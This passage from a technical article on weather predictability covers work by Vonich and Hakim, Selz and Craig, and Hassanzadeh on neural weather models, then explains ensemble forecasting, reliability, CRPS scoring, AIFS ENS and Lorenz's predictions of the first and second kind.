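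Žagar and Szunyogh criticised the methods of Zhang's team, partly over model error. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that model error has no bearing on an intrinsic limit, which assumes a perfect model. This is true of the definition, but a twin experiment measures how fast errors grow in the model, so its result applies to the atmosphere only if errors grow equally fast there.

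### Large-scale errors in real forecasts

In practice, large-scale errors may degrade forecasts more than the smallest-scale errors, on which the 1969 argument concentrates. Durran and Gingrich tested this with an updated version of Lorenz's 1969 model that had 24 bands of scale. They gave it initial errors similar to those in a regional forecasting system, then removed the errors from some bands. Removing the initial errors at scales below 400 km left the forecast errors practically unchanged from hour 6 onward. Error growth slowed considerably when they instead removed the initial errors above 400 km. Errors at scales of about 100 km then took about 18 hours to reach a third of their maximum, instead of 6.

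The explanation is that large-scale errors spread rapidly to smaller scales, as Lorenz noticed in 1969. An error of 0.2 per cent in the kinetic energy density at 400 km is as large in absolute terms as a 100 per cent error at 10 km, because the density at 10 km is only 40^(−5/3) ≈ 0.002 times that at 400 km. Since energy is proportional to the square of speed, this is an error of roughly 5 per cent in the winds at 400 km. Such an error saturates the smallest scales first, so a researcher who looks only at relative errors could wrongly conclude that it began there.

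Durran and Gingrich's model matched the growth of errors in detailed simulations of two US East Coast snowstorms surprisingly well. It leaves out baroclinic instability and the dynamics of convective clouds, and it treats the atmosphere as the same everywhere and in every direction. Their result mainly concerns practical predictability, because small-scale errors would still limit how far ahead forecasters could predict if they removed every large-scale error.

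### Starting states fitted to the known outcome

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for the best possible starting states. They used GraphCast, a neural network that takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and calculates the next state, another six hours later. Feeding its output back in produces a forecast of any length. GraphCast was trained on data for 1979–2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Vonich and Hakim used a version with a 1° grid, about 110 km at the equator, so their results concern only large-scale weather.

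Their method works backwards from the outcome. They start with the ERA5 state for some date, run a forecast and compare it with what ERA5 shows for the following days. If L is the average squared error over the whole forecast, calculus gives the effect on L of a small change in each number in the starting state. They then move every number slightly in the direction that reduces L:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η ∂L/∂xₙ

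Here xₙ is the starting state after n corrections, and η sets the step size. After many corrections for a two-day forecast, they lengthen the forecast by three days and continue. Fitting a long forecast all at once would be much harder, because its error depends very irregularly on the starting state.

Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020. The adjusted states reduced the mean-square error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error about 63 per cent lower. The reductions in mean-square error ranged from 77 to 91 per cent. For 61 of the dates, they extended the fitting to 32 days and used more precise arithmetic. The anomaly correlation for the height of the 500-millibar surface then stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained statistically significant until day 33. Most variables kept nearly realistic variability,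 so the forecasts did not achieve this by smoothing the weather towards an average.

Some of the adjustments probably correct real errors in ERA5. On average, they strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other research suggests that parts of this circulation are too weak in ERA5. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced forecast error by only 1–2 per cent over 30 days, so almost all the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

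Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design, to find out how much of the improvement depended on GraphCast. At four days, where Pangu-Weather's improvement peaked, its mean-square error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of its forecasts became worse. The two networks had improved by similar amounts in Vonich and Hakim's earlier study of a single heatwave, but the larger sample considerably weakens that result. The comparison puts Pangu-Weather at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it accepts only one of the two adjusted states, does not use vertical velocity and needed the data interpolated to a finer grid. Still, much of the adjustment evidently compensates for GraphCast's faults.

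Vonich and Hakim argue that the natural explanation for month-long skill is an atmosphere at least this predictable at large scales. This does not follow, because a chaotic model can often reproduce an unpredictable history after the fact. For example, suppose a real system follows Lorenz's rule from the three-variable model (double a number below one half, and otherwise double its distance from 1) but also receives a random kick of up to 0.001 at each step. The effect of each kick doubles at every later step, so nobody can forecast the system more than about ten steps ahead. But someone who knows its whole course afterwards can always find a starting value from which the rule without kicks stays within 0.001 of that course. Mathematicians call this *shadowing*. It is possible because a kick at step n requires a correction to the start of at most 0.001/2ⁿ, and these corrections add up to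 no more than 0.001.

GraphCast is sensitive enough for such steering. In a twin experiment, its errors doubled about once a day after day 3. At this rate, a change grows about a billionfold in thirty days. Vonich and Hakim found that ordinary single-precision numbers were too coarse for fitting forecasts longer than 14 days, because longer fits need finer adjustments. The starting state contains more than ten million numbers, and adjusting them this finely can compensate for events that no forecaster could have anticipated. Shadowing would also explain why so much of the improvement disappears in another network.

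A good starting state would not contradict the finite-horizon butterfly effect either, because that effect still allows a perfect forecast from a perfect start. Vonich and Hakim also define the limit differently, as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. That limit can be much longer than the horizon for a forecaster who does not know the future. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time.

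### Neural networks without the finite-horizon butterfly effect

The networks also differ from physics-based models in how small errors grow. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig started Pangu-Weather from states that differed by smaller and smaller amounts and compared the results with those of ICON, a German physics-based model. In ICON, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so each further reduction extended the forecast by less. In Pangu-Weather, small differences doubled about once a day regardless of their size. At that rate, each tenfold cut in the initial error would extend the forecast by another 3.3 days, without limit. The network is chaotic in the same sense as Lorenz's three-variable model, but it lacks the finite-horizon butterfly effect.

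In a 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig found the same gap in networks of very different designs, including one with a physics-based component. The rapid growth seen in some networks came from rounding errors in graphics processors, and it shrank or vanished on ordinary processors. Because the designs differed so much, they suspected that the training data caused the gap.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, identify coarse-graining as the relevant property of the data. Coarse-graining removes small and fast processes, and some variables altogether. Their first clue came from predicting the weather backwards in time. They trained one network on pairs of ERA5 states to calculate the next day's weather, and a second network of identical design to calculate the previous day's. The anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days into the future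 and 6.5 days into the past.

A physics-based model can't be run backwards like this, because friction and mixing, which erase small differences forwards in time, amplify them explosively in reverse. In Lorenz's three-variable model, the Lyapunov exponents, which are the average rates at which small errors grow or shrink in each independent direction, are about 0.91, 0 and −14.57 per time unit. Running time backwards changes their signs, so errors grow at about 16 times the forward rate and also throw the trajectory off the attractor. A neural network avoids this because it was trained only on states on or near the attractor, and it estimates which earlier state best fits the present one instead of reversing the equations. Coarse-graining makes this estimate easier by removing the scales at which dissipation is strongest.

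#### The two-scale Lorenz 96 model

To test the explanation in a system whose every detail they knew, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the two-scale model that Lorenz introduced in 1996. It has eight slow variables, X₁ to X₈, which represent large-scale weather at points around a circle. Each has 32 fast variables, Y, which represent small-scale processes. With the values they chose for the constants, the equations are

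dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of the 32 Y belonging to Xᵢ)

dYⱼ/dt = −100 Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yⱼ + Xᵢ

where Yⱼ is one of the fast variables that belong to Xᵢ. The products carry disturbances between neighbours, the terms −Xᵢ and −10Yⱼ are damping, and 20 is a constant forcing. The last term in each equation couples the two scales. One time unit represents about five days.

The team trained twelve networks of the same design on data from this model. Six ran forwards and six backwards. In each direction, three networks saw only the slow variables and three saw all 264, with time steps of 1, 5 or 10 steps of the numerical solver. They then measured how fast very small errors grow in the slow variables:

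| System | Growth rate of small errors in X, per time unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz 96 equations | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network with X and Y, 1 solver step | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network with X only, 1 solver step | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network with X only, 10 solver steps | 2.81 | 30 hours |

The network with complete data and the shortest step behaved much like the equations. Small errors grew rapidly at first, and the matching network for running backwards soon became numerically unstable. The network that saw only the slow variables at the longest step could predict both the future and the past, and its errors grew at the same rate whatever their size. Its forecast errors in the slow variables were about one seventh as large as the first network's.

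Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a network can forecast better without the fast variables because it still learns their average effect on the slow ones but does not have to carry forward errors in the fast ones. By contrast, a finer grid usually helps a physics-based model, because programmers have to supply formulas for whatever the grid leaves out, and these formulas are a major source of error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' reasoning may also partly explain why weather networks do so well with only about 40 years of data. An earlier estimate put the requirement at 10³⁰ years, but it assumed that forecasters would search the record for a close match to today's weather.

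The experiment rules out two other explanations for the missing butterfly effect. All twelve networks minimised the same squared error, so a tendency to predict smooth averages cannot be the main cause. The training data also came straight from the equations, which rules out artefacts from the way reconstructions such as ERA5 combine models with observations.

#### Shorter time steps in Pangu-Weather

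Pangu-Weather has four separately trained networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, and normally uses the 24-hour network for most of each forecast. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network alone, the period of skilful forecasts fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the one-hour network. In the one-hour network, tiny differences grew fastest at small scales, saturated there and then spread to larger scales, much as they do in ICON.

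This fits their explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 experiment. The one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, and its errors accumulate with every run. It also develops unphysical behaviour near the poles and produces too much variation at the smallest scales. Unlike in physics-based models, its fastest error growth does not always coincide with rain. Some of the lost skill may therefore come from an unstable network rather than realistic error growth. The effects are easier to separate in Lorenz 96, where changing the time step hardly altered the growth rate in networks given only X, while adding Y raised it almost ninefold. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the one-hour network reproduces the real butterfly effect, because even hourly ERA5 data leave out most small-scale processes.

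Their results also bear on Vonich and Hakim's suggestion that the lack of rapid small-scale error growth in neural networks may not be a defect, because such growth may have little influence on large-scale weather. In Lorenz 96, where the true growth rate is known, the network with only slow variables underestimated it about eightfold. So slow error growth in a network is not evidence that errors grow slowly in the system it imitates. But the same network forecast the slow variables well. This gives some support to a weaker version of Vonich and Hakim's idea, that errors in small, fast processes can grow very quickly and still remain too small for some time to spoil a large-scale forecast.

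#### Networks designed for ensembles

The tests by Selz and Craig mostly used networks that produce one forecast from each starting point. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that produce a range of forecasts by drawing random numbers: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS. The first three are purely data-driven, while NeuralGCM-ENS calculates the large-scale flow from physical equations. The study compared 50 five-day forecasts from each model with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, all starting on 26 June 2021, when there were many thunderstorms over North America.

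At wavelengths of 4,000 km and more, the differences between forecasts grew realistically. Models that began with smaller differences than ECMWF's caught up after about 12 hours. In all four models, the largest differences also moved to larger scales over time, as upscale error growth requires. At 400 km, however, ECMWF's forecasts and those of the three data-driven models already differed as much as they could at the start, so rapid growth could not be observed. The differences between NeuralGCM-ENS's forecasts started more than ten times smaller but did not grow. Chen and colleagues conclude that learned models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but at this scale only NeuralGCM-ENS began with differences small enough to test that.

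The team also compared how energy moved between scales. After four and a half days, small-scale motions in ECMWF's model had lost energy, while those in GenCast and AIFS-ENS had gained it. The change in FourCastNet 3 fluctuated around zero. NeuralGCM-ENS came closest to the physics-based result but had too little small-scale energy overall. The comparison used only one starting date, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Still, they show that a network can forecast well and have a realistic energy spectrum even if it doesn't move energy between scales the way the atmosphere does. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether physics lost through coarse-graining also contributes to the networks' failures on unprecedented extremes.

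Vonich and Hakim propose running their adjusted starting states in physics-based models. The most informative choice would be a model fine enough to simulate thunderstorms. If forecasts from these states stayed skilful for a month in such a model, the case for a two-week limit on large-scale weather would be much weaker. A quick loss of skill would be harder to interpret, because states fitted to GraphCast's faults would also do badly in a model with different faults.

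## Ensemble forecasting

Since nobody can know the present state of the atmosphere exactly, meteorologists now forecast a probability distribution of future states as well as a single trajectory. They estimate the distribution with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states or use slightly different versions of the model. Ensembles are useful even a few days ahead, because some weather situations are much more predictable than others. *Predicting the uncertainty of numerical weather forecasts* (Ehrendorfer, 1997) shows the daily scores of ECMWF's five-day forecasts for Europe in late 1995. Most were good, but a few, such as the one for 17 November, were poor. A forecaster with only one run cannot tell in advance whether it will be good or poor.

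### From one trajectory to a distribution

Lewis (2005), in *Roots of ensemble forecasting*, names Eric Eady as the first meteorologist to object to purely deterministic forecasts, in the early 1950s, just as computers were producing their first successful ones. In principle the alternative is simple. If a model has N variables that change according to dxₖ/dt = Φₖ(x), the probability density p(x, t) of its state obeys the Liouville equation:

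∂p/∂t + Σₖ ∂(pΦₖ)/∂xₖ = 0

Probability moves with the trajectories and never appears or disappears, like the mass of a moving fluid. The equation is linear in p even if the model is chaotic, but it is hard to solve for models with many variables. With ten values for each of N variables, a table of p needs 10ᴺ entries, which is 1,000 for Lorenz's three-variable model and far more than any computer can store for a weather model.

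In *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969), Edward Epstein proposed approximate solutions. Lewis (2014), in *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction*, explains that the method calculates how the means, variances and covariances of the model's variables change over time. Lorenz's equation dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y shows what this involves. Averaging it over the distribution gives

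dE[Y]/dt = rE[X] − E[XZ] − E[Y],

where E[XZ] equals E[X]E[Z] plus the covariance of X and Z. A single forecast from the average starting state leaves out the covariance, so it generally drifts away from the true mean. To include the covariance, a forecaster needs an equation for E[XZ]:

dE[XZ]/dt = s(E[YZ] − E[XZ]) + E[X²Y] − bE[XZ]

This contains the third-order moment E[X²Y], whose equation contains fourth-order moments, and so on without end. Meteorologists call this the closure problem. They have to end the sequence with an assumption, for example that the higher moments are those of a normal distribution.

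Even then, N variables require N equations for the means and N(N + 1)/2 for the variances and covariances. The three-variable model needs nine equations, but a model with ten million variables, the size Palmer gives for weather models in 2006, needs about 50 trillion. Means and variances also describe some distributions badly. Faragó (1978), in *Introduction of the characteristic function in stochastic dynamic modelling*, pointed out that an uncertain initial state can develop into a distribution with several peaks. If half the probability in the Lorenz model ends up in each lobe, the mean lies between them.

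In 1974 Cecil Leith proposed the Monte Carlo method as a substitute that needs less computation. A forecaster draws M starting states at random from the distribution of possible present states, runs the ordinary model from each, and treats the results as a sample from the future distribution. This takes M model runs but no new equations or closure assumption. The resulting estimates have sampling error. If the model's true probability of rain is q, the share of runs with rain has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/M), which is 6.5 percentage points for q = 0.3 and M = 50. Halving this error takes four times as many runs.

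Ehrendorfer gives three reasons why weather services did not adopt ensembles until the 1990s: computers were too slow, there was no accepted way of choosing the starting states, and errors in the models were too large compared with errors in the starting states. In 1983 Ross Hoffman and Eugenia Kalnay suggested an alternative that needed no extra computation, combining the latest forecast for a given date with earlier forecasts for that date. But Palmer, Buizza and colleagues found in *Ensemble prediction* that only about five such forecasts are recent enough to be useful, and that their errors are correlated. According to Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) introduced true ensembles in 1992, and Canada followed soon after. ECMWF ran 32 perturbed forecasts a day until December 1996 and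 then 50. By the method's 25th anniversary, forecasts at every range, from a few days ahead to climate projections, were based on ensembles (Buizza, 2018).

### Perturbing the starting state

None of these centres used Leith's method in its pure form. ECMWF chose perturbations likely to have a large effect, and Palmer gives three reasons for this choice. Small errors do not grow in most of the millions of directions in which a weather model's state can vary, so random perturbations explore the future distribution inefficiently. Forecasters also know only part of the error in the starting state. A humidity reading, for instance, may reflect a local eddy that the model cannot represent. Finally, users would lose confidence in an ensemble if none of its members predicted severe weather that then occurred.

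It finds them by calculating *singular vectors*. For a small error δx in the starting state, the error at a later time is approximately Mδx, where M (here a matrix, not the number of members) depends on that day's weather. The leading singular vector is the δx that maximises

|Mδx|²/|δx|².

The next one does the same among directions independent of the first, and so on. Suppose a model has 1,000 directions, and that over two days errors grow tenfold in one of them and halve in all the others. A random error of size 1 shrinks to about √(0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 0.25) ≈ 0.59, while an error of the same size along the leading singular vector grows to 10. In real models, some 20 to 30 singular vectors grow much faster than the rest. For errors as large as those in real starting states, the linear approximation holds for about two days.

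Ehrendorfer describes a test with another three-variable model by Lorenz. For each of a hundred starting distributions, the later variance of one variable was nearly the same whether computed from two singular vectors or from 100,000 random runs. ECMWF's 1997 system created its 50 perturbed starting states by adding each of 25 combinations of singular vectors to the best estimate of the starting state and subtracting each from it.

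NCEP used *bred vectors*. Its forecasters added a small random perturbation to the starting state, ran the model with and without it for a short time, and scaled the difference between the two runs back to the size of the original perturbation. They added this difference to the next starting state and repeated the cycle. After a few days, the difference consisted mostly of patterns that had been growing in the recent weather, whereas singular vectors contain the patterns that will grow fastest from the current starting state.

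The Canadian weather service used an *ensemble of data assimilations*. Data assimilation estimates the present state by combining new observations with a short forecast. The service ran it several times in parallel, adding different random errors to the observations each time, so that the spread of the resulting estimates roughly matched the real uncertainty. This method comes closest to Leith's idea, but the spread is too small if the assumed errors leave out some of the real ones.

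Palmer, who worked at ECMWF, compared the three ensembles for May to July 2002. The American and Canadian centres had made their initial perturbations too large so that the spread would be right several days later, while ECMWF's perturbations seemed to grow more realistically. ECMWF has since changed its method and now combines an ensemble of data assimilations with singular vectors.

### Perturbing the model

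Running a forecast from different starting states cannot represent errors in the model itself. Meteorologists in the 1990s believed that model errors contributed about as much to forecast error as errors in the starting state between days two and five, and more after that. An important source of model error is parametrisations, the formulas for processes too small for the model's grid. Many different small-scale situations are compatible with the same large-scale weather, but a conventional parametrisation always returns the same value for that weather.

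ECMWF used to multiply the combined effect of these formulas by a random factor that varied smoothly in space and time. In November 2024 it switched to varying uncertain quantities inside the individual formulas, such as the rate at which clouds mix with the surrounding air. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that this upgrade brought the largest improvement in ECMWF's ensemble scores for the upper air since 2011. But the upgrade also changed how the system uses temperature observations, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the new perturbations.

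### Why the ensemble mean beats a single run

At long range, the real weather y and the M ensemble members are independent draws from climatology, with variance σ², so a single run has the saturation error of 2σ². The ensemble mean x̄ has a variance of only σ²/M, so that

E[(x̄ − y)²] = σ²/M + σ² = σ²(1 + 1/M).

At lead times so long that the forecasts have no skill, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is 1.5σ² for two members, 1.1σ² for ten and 1.02σ² for fifty. With more members it approaches σ², the error of climatology. Averaging has much the same effect as shrinking the anomalies of a single forecast. Features common to the members remain, while storms that appear in a different place in each member largely cancel out.

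The same formula applies at shorter range if s², the variance of the forecast distribution for that day, replaces σ². In a large ensemble, the root-mean-square error of a typical member is then √2 times that of the mean. Palmer and colleagues warn against concluding that the members are just degraded versions of the unperturbed forecast, which is close to the ensemble mean in the first few days. For a single normally distributed quantity, such as the temperature at Heathrow, a random member of a perfect ensemble is closer to the truth than the mean in arctan(2)/π ≈ 35 per cent of cases. The share falls to 7 per cent for ten independent quantities and to about one in a million for a hundred. A member can therefore be the best forecast for southern England, though almost never for the whole hemisphere.

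ECMWF once tested reducing the perturbations by 30 to 50 per cent. The individual members became more accurate, but the probabilities became worse because the members stayed too close together when the weather was hard to predict.

Looking only at the mean also obscures risks. Palmer illustrates this with a builder who laid three thousand square yards of concrete after a forecast minimum of 5 °C and lost it all to frost. In an imaginary world where the right lobe of the Lorenz attractor represents frost and the left lobe represents no frost, some ensembles have a frost-free mean even though several members end in the right lobe, and the builder needs to know how many do.

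### Reliability and spread

A 30 per cent forecast of rain is compatible with both rain and no rain, so one outcome can hardly refute it. Forecasters instead look at all the occasions on which they gave a 30 per cent chance. If it rained on about 30 per cent of them, and the other probabilities they gave also match the observed frequencies, the forecasts are *reliable*. Smith (2006), in *Predictability past, predictability present*, gives the example of a trader who bets only when the forecast probability of winning exceeds 90 per cent. If he makes many such bets and wins only half, he has strong evidence that the forecasts are unreliable.

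In a reliable ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member. One test of this is to rank each observation among the M members. Each observation should be equally likely to fall into any of the M + 1 positions, so a histogram of the ranks should be flat. If the members are too close together, the observation often lies outside their range and the histogram is U-shaped. The histogram has a hump if the members are too far apart, and it slopes if they are systematically too high or too low.

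The other test compares spread with error. Over many cases, the mean-square error of the ensemble mean should equal the average variance of its M members times (1 + 1/M), if the variance is calculated with M − 1 in the denominator. So with 50 members, the spread and the root-mean-square error should be nearly equal. In 39 forecasts from 2004 and 2005, Palmer and colleagues found that the two matched well for ECMWF's ensemble, with slightly too little spread in temperature and, early on, slightly too much in pressure heights.

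However, an ensemble with the same spread every day could pass this test, which only compares averages, without distinguishing predictable days from unpredictable ones. Palmer and colleagues measured the benefit of a varying spread using an imaginary casino that took bets on Heathrow's temperature seven days ahead. The casino based its odds on ECMWF's best single forecast and the average size of its past errors. A gambler who started with £1 on 1 January 2003 and divided all his money among the bets each day according to the ensemble's probabilities would have had more than £10³⁰ after a year, an average gain of about 21 per cent a day. Some of this gain may come from a better central forecast rather than a better estimate of the uncertainty.

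An ensemble also contains information about sequences of days. Smith describes an electricity producer who must buy gas before a long cold spell. Suppose 10 per cent of the members forecast cold on each of four consecutive days. If they are the same members every day, the probability of a four-day cold spell is 10 per cent. If different members forecast cold each day, the probability may be close to zero, although the forecast probability for each day is the same in both cases.

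### The continuous ranked probability score

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) measures the whole distribution at once. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the quantity is at most z, and let y be the observed value. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where 1{z ≥ y} is 0 below the observation and 1 from there upwards. Lower scores are better. The score has the same unit as the quantity itself, and for a single forecast without probabilities it is simply the absolute error.

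Take an ensemble of three temperatures, 1, 4 and 7 °C, and an observation of 6 °C. F is 1/3 between 1 and 4 °C, 2/3 between 4 and 7 °C, and 1 above that. The integral has three parts:

- from 1 to 4 °C, (1/3)² × 3 = 0.33
- from 4 to 6 °C, (2/3)² × 2 = 0.89
- from 6 to 7 °C, (2/3 − 1)² × 1 = 0.11

The CRPS is therefore 1.33 °C. An equivalent formula for M members is

CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

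The first term is the members' average distance from the observation, and the second improves the score as the members get farther from one another. The table shows the score for four ensembles with the same mean of 4 °C, again with an observation of 6 °C.

| Members (°C) | Average distance from observation | Credit for spread | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 2.00 | 0.44 | 1.56 |
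| 1, 4, 7 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| −2, 4, 10 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 2.00 |

Too little spread and too much both make the score worse. Averaged over many cases, no forecast distribution scores better than the one the outcomes come from. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*, and forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misstating the probabilities. A lucky guess can still score better in a single case, since an ensemble of three sixes would have scored zero.

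### Reliable forecasts that say nothing new

If frost occurs on 30 of every 100 winter nights, a forecast of 30 per cent every night is perfectly reliable, but it has no skill because it only repeats the climatological frequency. Suppose another forecaster gives 60 per cent on 40 of the nights and 10 per cent on the other 60, and frost occurs on 24 nights in the first group and 6 in the second. These forecasts are just as reliable, but they also separate the nights with a higher risk of frost from those with a lower risk. The mean-square difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for frost, 0 for none) is 0.21 for the constant forecast and 0.15 for the varying one.

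The difference matters to a fruit grower who can protect his crop for a night at a cost C and otherwise loses L in a frost. He should protect it whenever the probability of frost exceeds C/L. If C is 0.2L, a grower using the constant forecast protects every night and spends 100 × 0.2L = 20L. With the second forecaster, he spends 8L protecting on 40 nights and loses 6L to frost on the others, for a total of 14L. With perfect forecasts he would spend only 6L. The second forecaster therefore achieves (20 − 14)/(20 − 6) = 43 per cent of the possible saving. This percentage is called the *potential economic value* of a forecast, and it is zero for climatology by definition.

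The value of a better forecast depends on the user. If protection cost a grower only one twentieth of the loss, the grower would protect every night with either forecaster and gain nothing from the better one. Palmer and colleagues found that a single ECMWF rain forecast had no value for users with very low or very high cost–loss ratios, while the ensemble was useful to a wider range of users.

Reliability is only a minimum requirement for an ensemble forecast. Kocsis and Baran follow the usual principle that forecasters should make their distributions as narrow as they can while keeping them reliable. As the lead time grows, a reliable ensemble spreads out until it matches climatology. Beyond the predictability horizon, its probabilities are still reliable but no longer depend on today's weather.

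### GenCast and AIFS ENS

Developers trained the first neural networks for weather forecasting to minimise squared error. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the best forecast by this measure shows a half-strength storm in both places. Ensembles of such forecasts are too smooth, and their members differ too little. Networks that draw random numbers, such as GenCast and AIFS ENS, avoid both problems.

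Google DeepMind introduced GenCast, a diffusion model, in December 2024. Kocsis and Baran describe its skill as comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In training, the network receives the preceding weather and a real weather state with random noise added, and learns to remove the noise. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and gradually removes it until a plausible next state remains. Starting from different noise produces a different ensemble member. Each forecast step requires many passes through the network, so the method needs a relatively large amount of computation.

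ECMWF's ensemble network, AIFS ENS, needs only one pass per step because its developers trained it directly on a version of the CRPS. According to ECMWF's guide, *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the network receives a past state of the atmosphere and makes several forecasts from it, each with different random noise inside the network. A program scores the group of forecasts against what happened at every grid point and adjusts the network's weights to lower the score. Over many repetitions, the network learns to turn the noise into differences between forecasts that are as large as the real uncertainty. The guide gives the size of the group as four, but Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* gives it as two.

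With so few members, the ordinary CRPS gives too little credit for spread, because its double sum also compares each member with itself. For two members, the corrected or "fair" score is

(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2,

whereas the ordinary score subtracts only |x₁ − x₂|/4. The fair score has a weakness of its own. It is zero whenever the observation lies between the two members, however far apart they are. Version 1 of AIFS ENS therefore used an "almost fair" CRPS, which mixes in a little of the ordinary one.

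ECMWF put AIFS ENS into operation on 1 July 2025, alongside its physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). The network produces 51 forecasts up to 15 days ahead, more than ten times faster than the physics-based ensemble and with about a thousandth of the energy. But its grid is coarser, with a spacing of 31 km rather than 9 km, and it still depends on the physics-based system to estimate its starting states. The table compares the first versions of AIFS with the physics-based forecasts. The results from Haiden and Chevallier cover both the ensemble and its single-forecast counterpart.

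| Forecast quantity | AIFS compared with physics-based forecasts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-air variables in general | Up to 25% better | Lang and Magnusson |
| Temperature about 16 km up | Worse | Lang and Magnusson |
| Temperature near the ground | Better at all lead times | Lang and Magnusson |
| Precipitation, medium range | About 10% better | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Much better | Haiden and Chevallier |
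| Intensity of tropical cyclones | Generally worse, because storms are too weak | Haiden and Chevallier |

The evidence on surface wind conflicts. Kocsis and Baran compared forecasts for 9,246 weather stations worldwide from July to November 2025 and found the physics-based ensemble substantially better at every lead time. Lang and Magnusson also found it better for wind. Yet ECMWF's advisory committee of national weather services concluded in October 2025 that AIFS was ahead, especially over Europe. The committee noted that the network does best over flat terrain, so the choice of stations may explain part of the disagreement. When Kocsis and Baran used each ensemble's recent errors to correct its forecasts statistically, the gap became much smaller and mattered mostly at short lead times. Much of the network's disadvantage was therefore a correctable error in the average or the spread.

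The coarser grid affects forecasts of heavy rain. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles warned early of a possible extreme event but underestimated the largest amounts, AIFS ENS more so. The network also predicts traces of rain in deserts far too often.

The spread of AIFS ENS was too large for many upper-air variables. Lang and Magnusson suspect that the cause lies in the starting states, which are perturbed in the same way as those of the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF tuned these perturbations to the physics-based ensemble's larger errors, so they produce too much spread in a more accurate forecast.

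ECMWF replaced the network with version 2 on 12 May 2026. The new version also forecasts ocean waves, and it was trained with a score that compares the fields at several spatial scales. The comparisons above concern version 1, so they may not hold in detail for version 2.

### Errors that the ensemble does not represent

An ensemble can only show uncertainty that its designers put into it or, in a network, that the training data contained. Suppose that all members share an error b, perhaps because the model always makes certain clouds too thin. The mean-square error of the ensemble mean is then

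s²(1 + 1/M) + b²,

while the spread still indicates only s². If b is as large as s, the typical error of a large ensemble's mean is about 1.4 times what the spread suggests. Adding members does not help, because they all have the same fault. During a heatwave in France on 30 April 2025, the physics-based ensemble predicted temperatures that were too low even one day ahead. Lang and Magnusson mention similar failures in other warm spells that season, whose cause ECMWF was still investigating.

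Random changes to the model's formulas cover some of these errors, but only in the processes the designers chose to vary and within the range they considered plausible. Statistical correction can remove b if the same error keeps recurring, but not the first time a new error appears.

AIFS ENS learned its uncertainty from past weather and has a similar limitation. In 2026, ECMWF prepared a new version of its physics-based system, which changed how the state of the atmosphere was estimated. AIFS ENS version 1 performed worse when its forecasts started from the new estimates, even though the atmosphere itself had not changed. ECMWF therefore trained version 2 further on data from the new system and introduced version 2 and the new system on the same day.

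Smith calls an ensemble *accountable* if its only fault is its limited number of members. He argues that such ensembles may never exist, because even the best possible settings of a weather model would not reproduce the atmosphere exactly. For common events, forecasters can still make the probabilities useful by checking them against thousands of outcomes and correcting them. Rare events are much harder to check. Suppose forecasters give an event a probability of 1 per cent on each of a hundred independent occasions. If they are right, the probability that it never occurs is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent. If the true probability is 2 per cent on each occasion, the probability that it never occurs is still 13 per cent.

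## Predictions of the first and second kind

Beyond the predictability horizon, a reliable weather ensemble only reproduces climatology. But climatology can change. In his 1975 paper on climatic predictability, Lorenz distinguished two ways of predicting how it changes.

He first had to settle what climate means. If it is the statistics of all the states that a system passes through in an infinite time, it never changes and leaves nothing to predict. Lorenz therefore defined climate by the statistics over a long but finite span. For a quantity f, such as temperature, and a span of length T that begins at time t, the simplest of these statistics is the average

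A(t) = (1/T) ∫ₜᵗ⁺ᵀ f(u) du.

A *prediction of the first kind* states how such statistics will change as the span moves forward in time. Lorenz's examples were whether the next winter will be colder than normal and whether the next century will be colder than this one. These predictions are for particular dates and depend on the system's present state.

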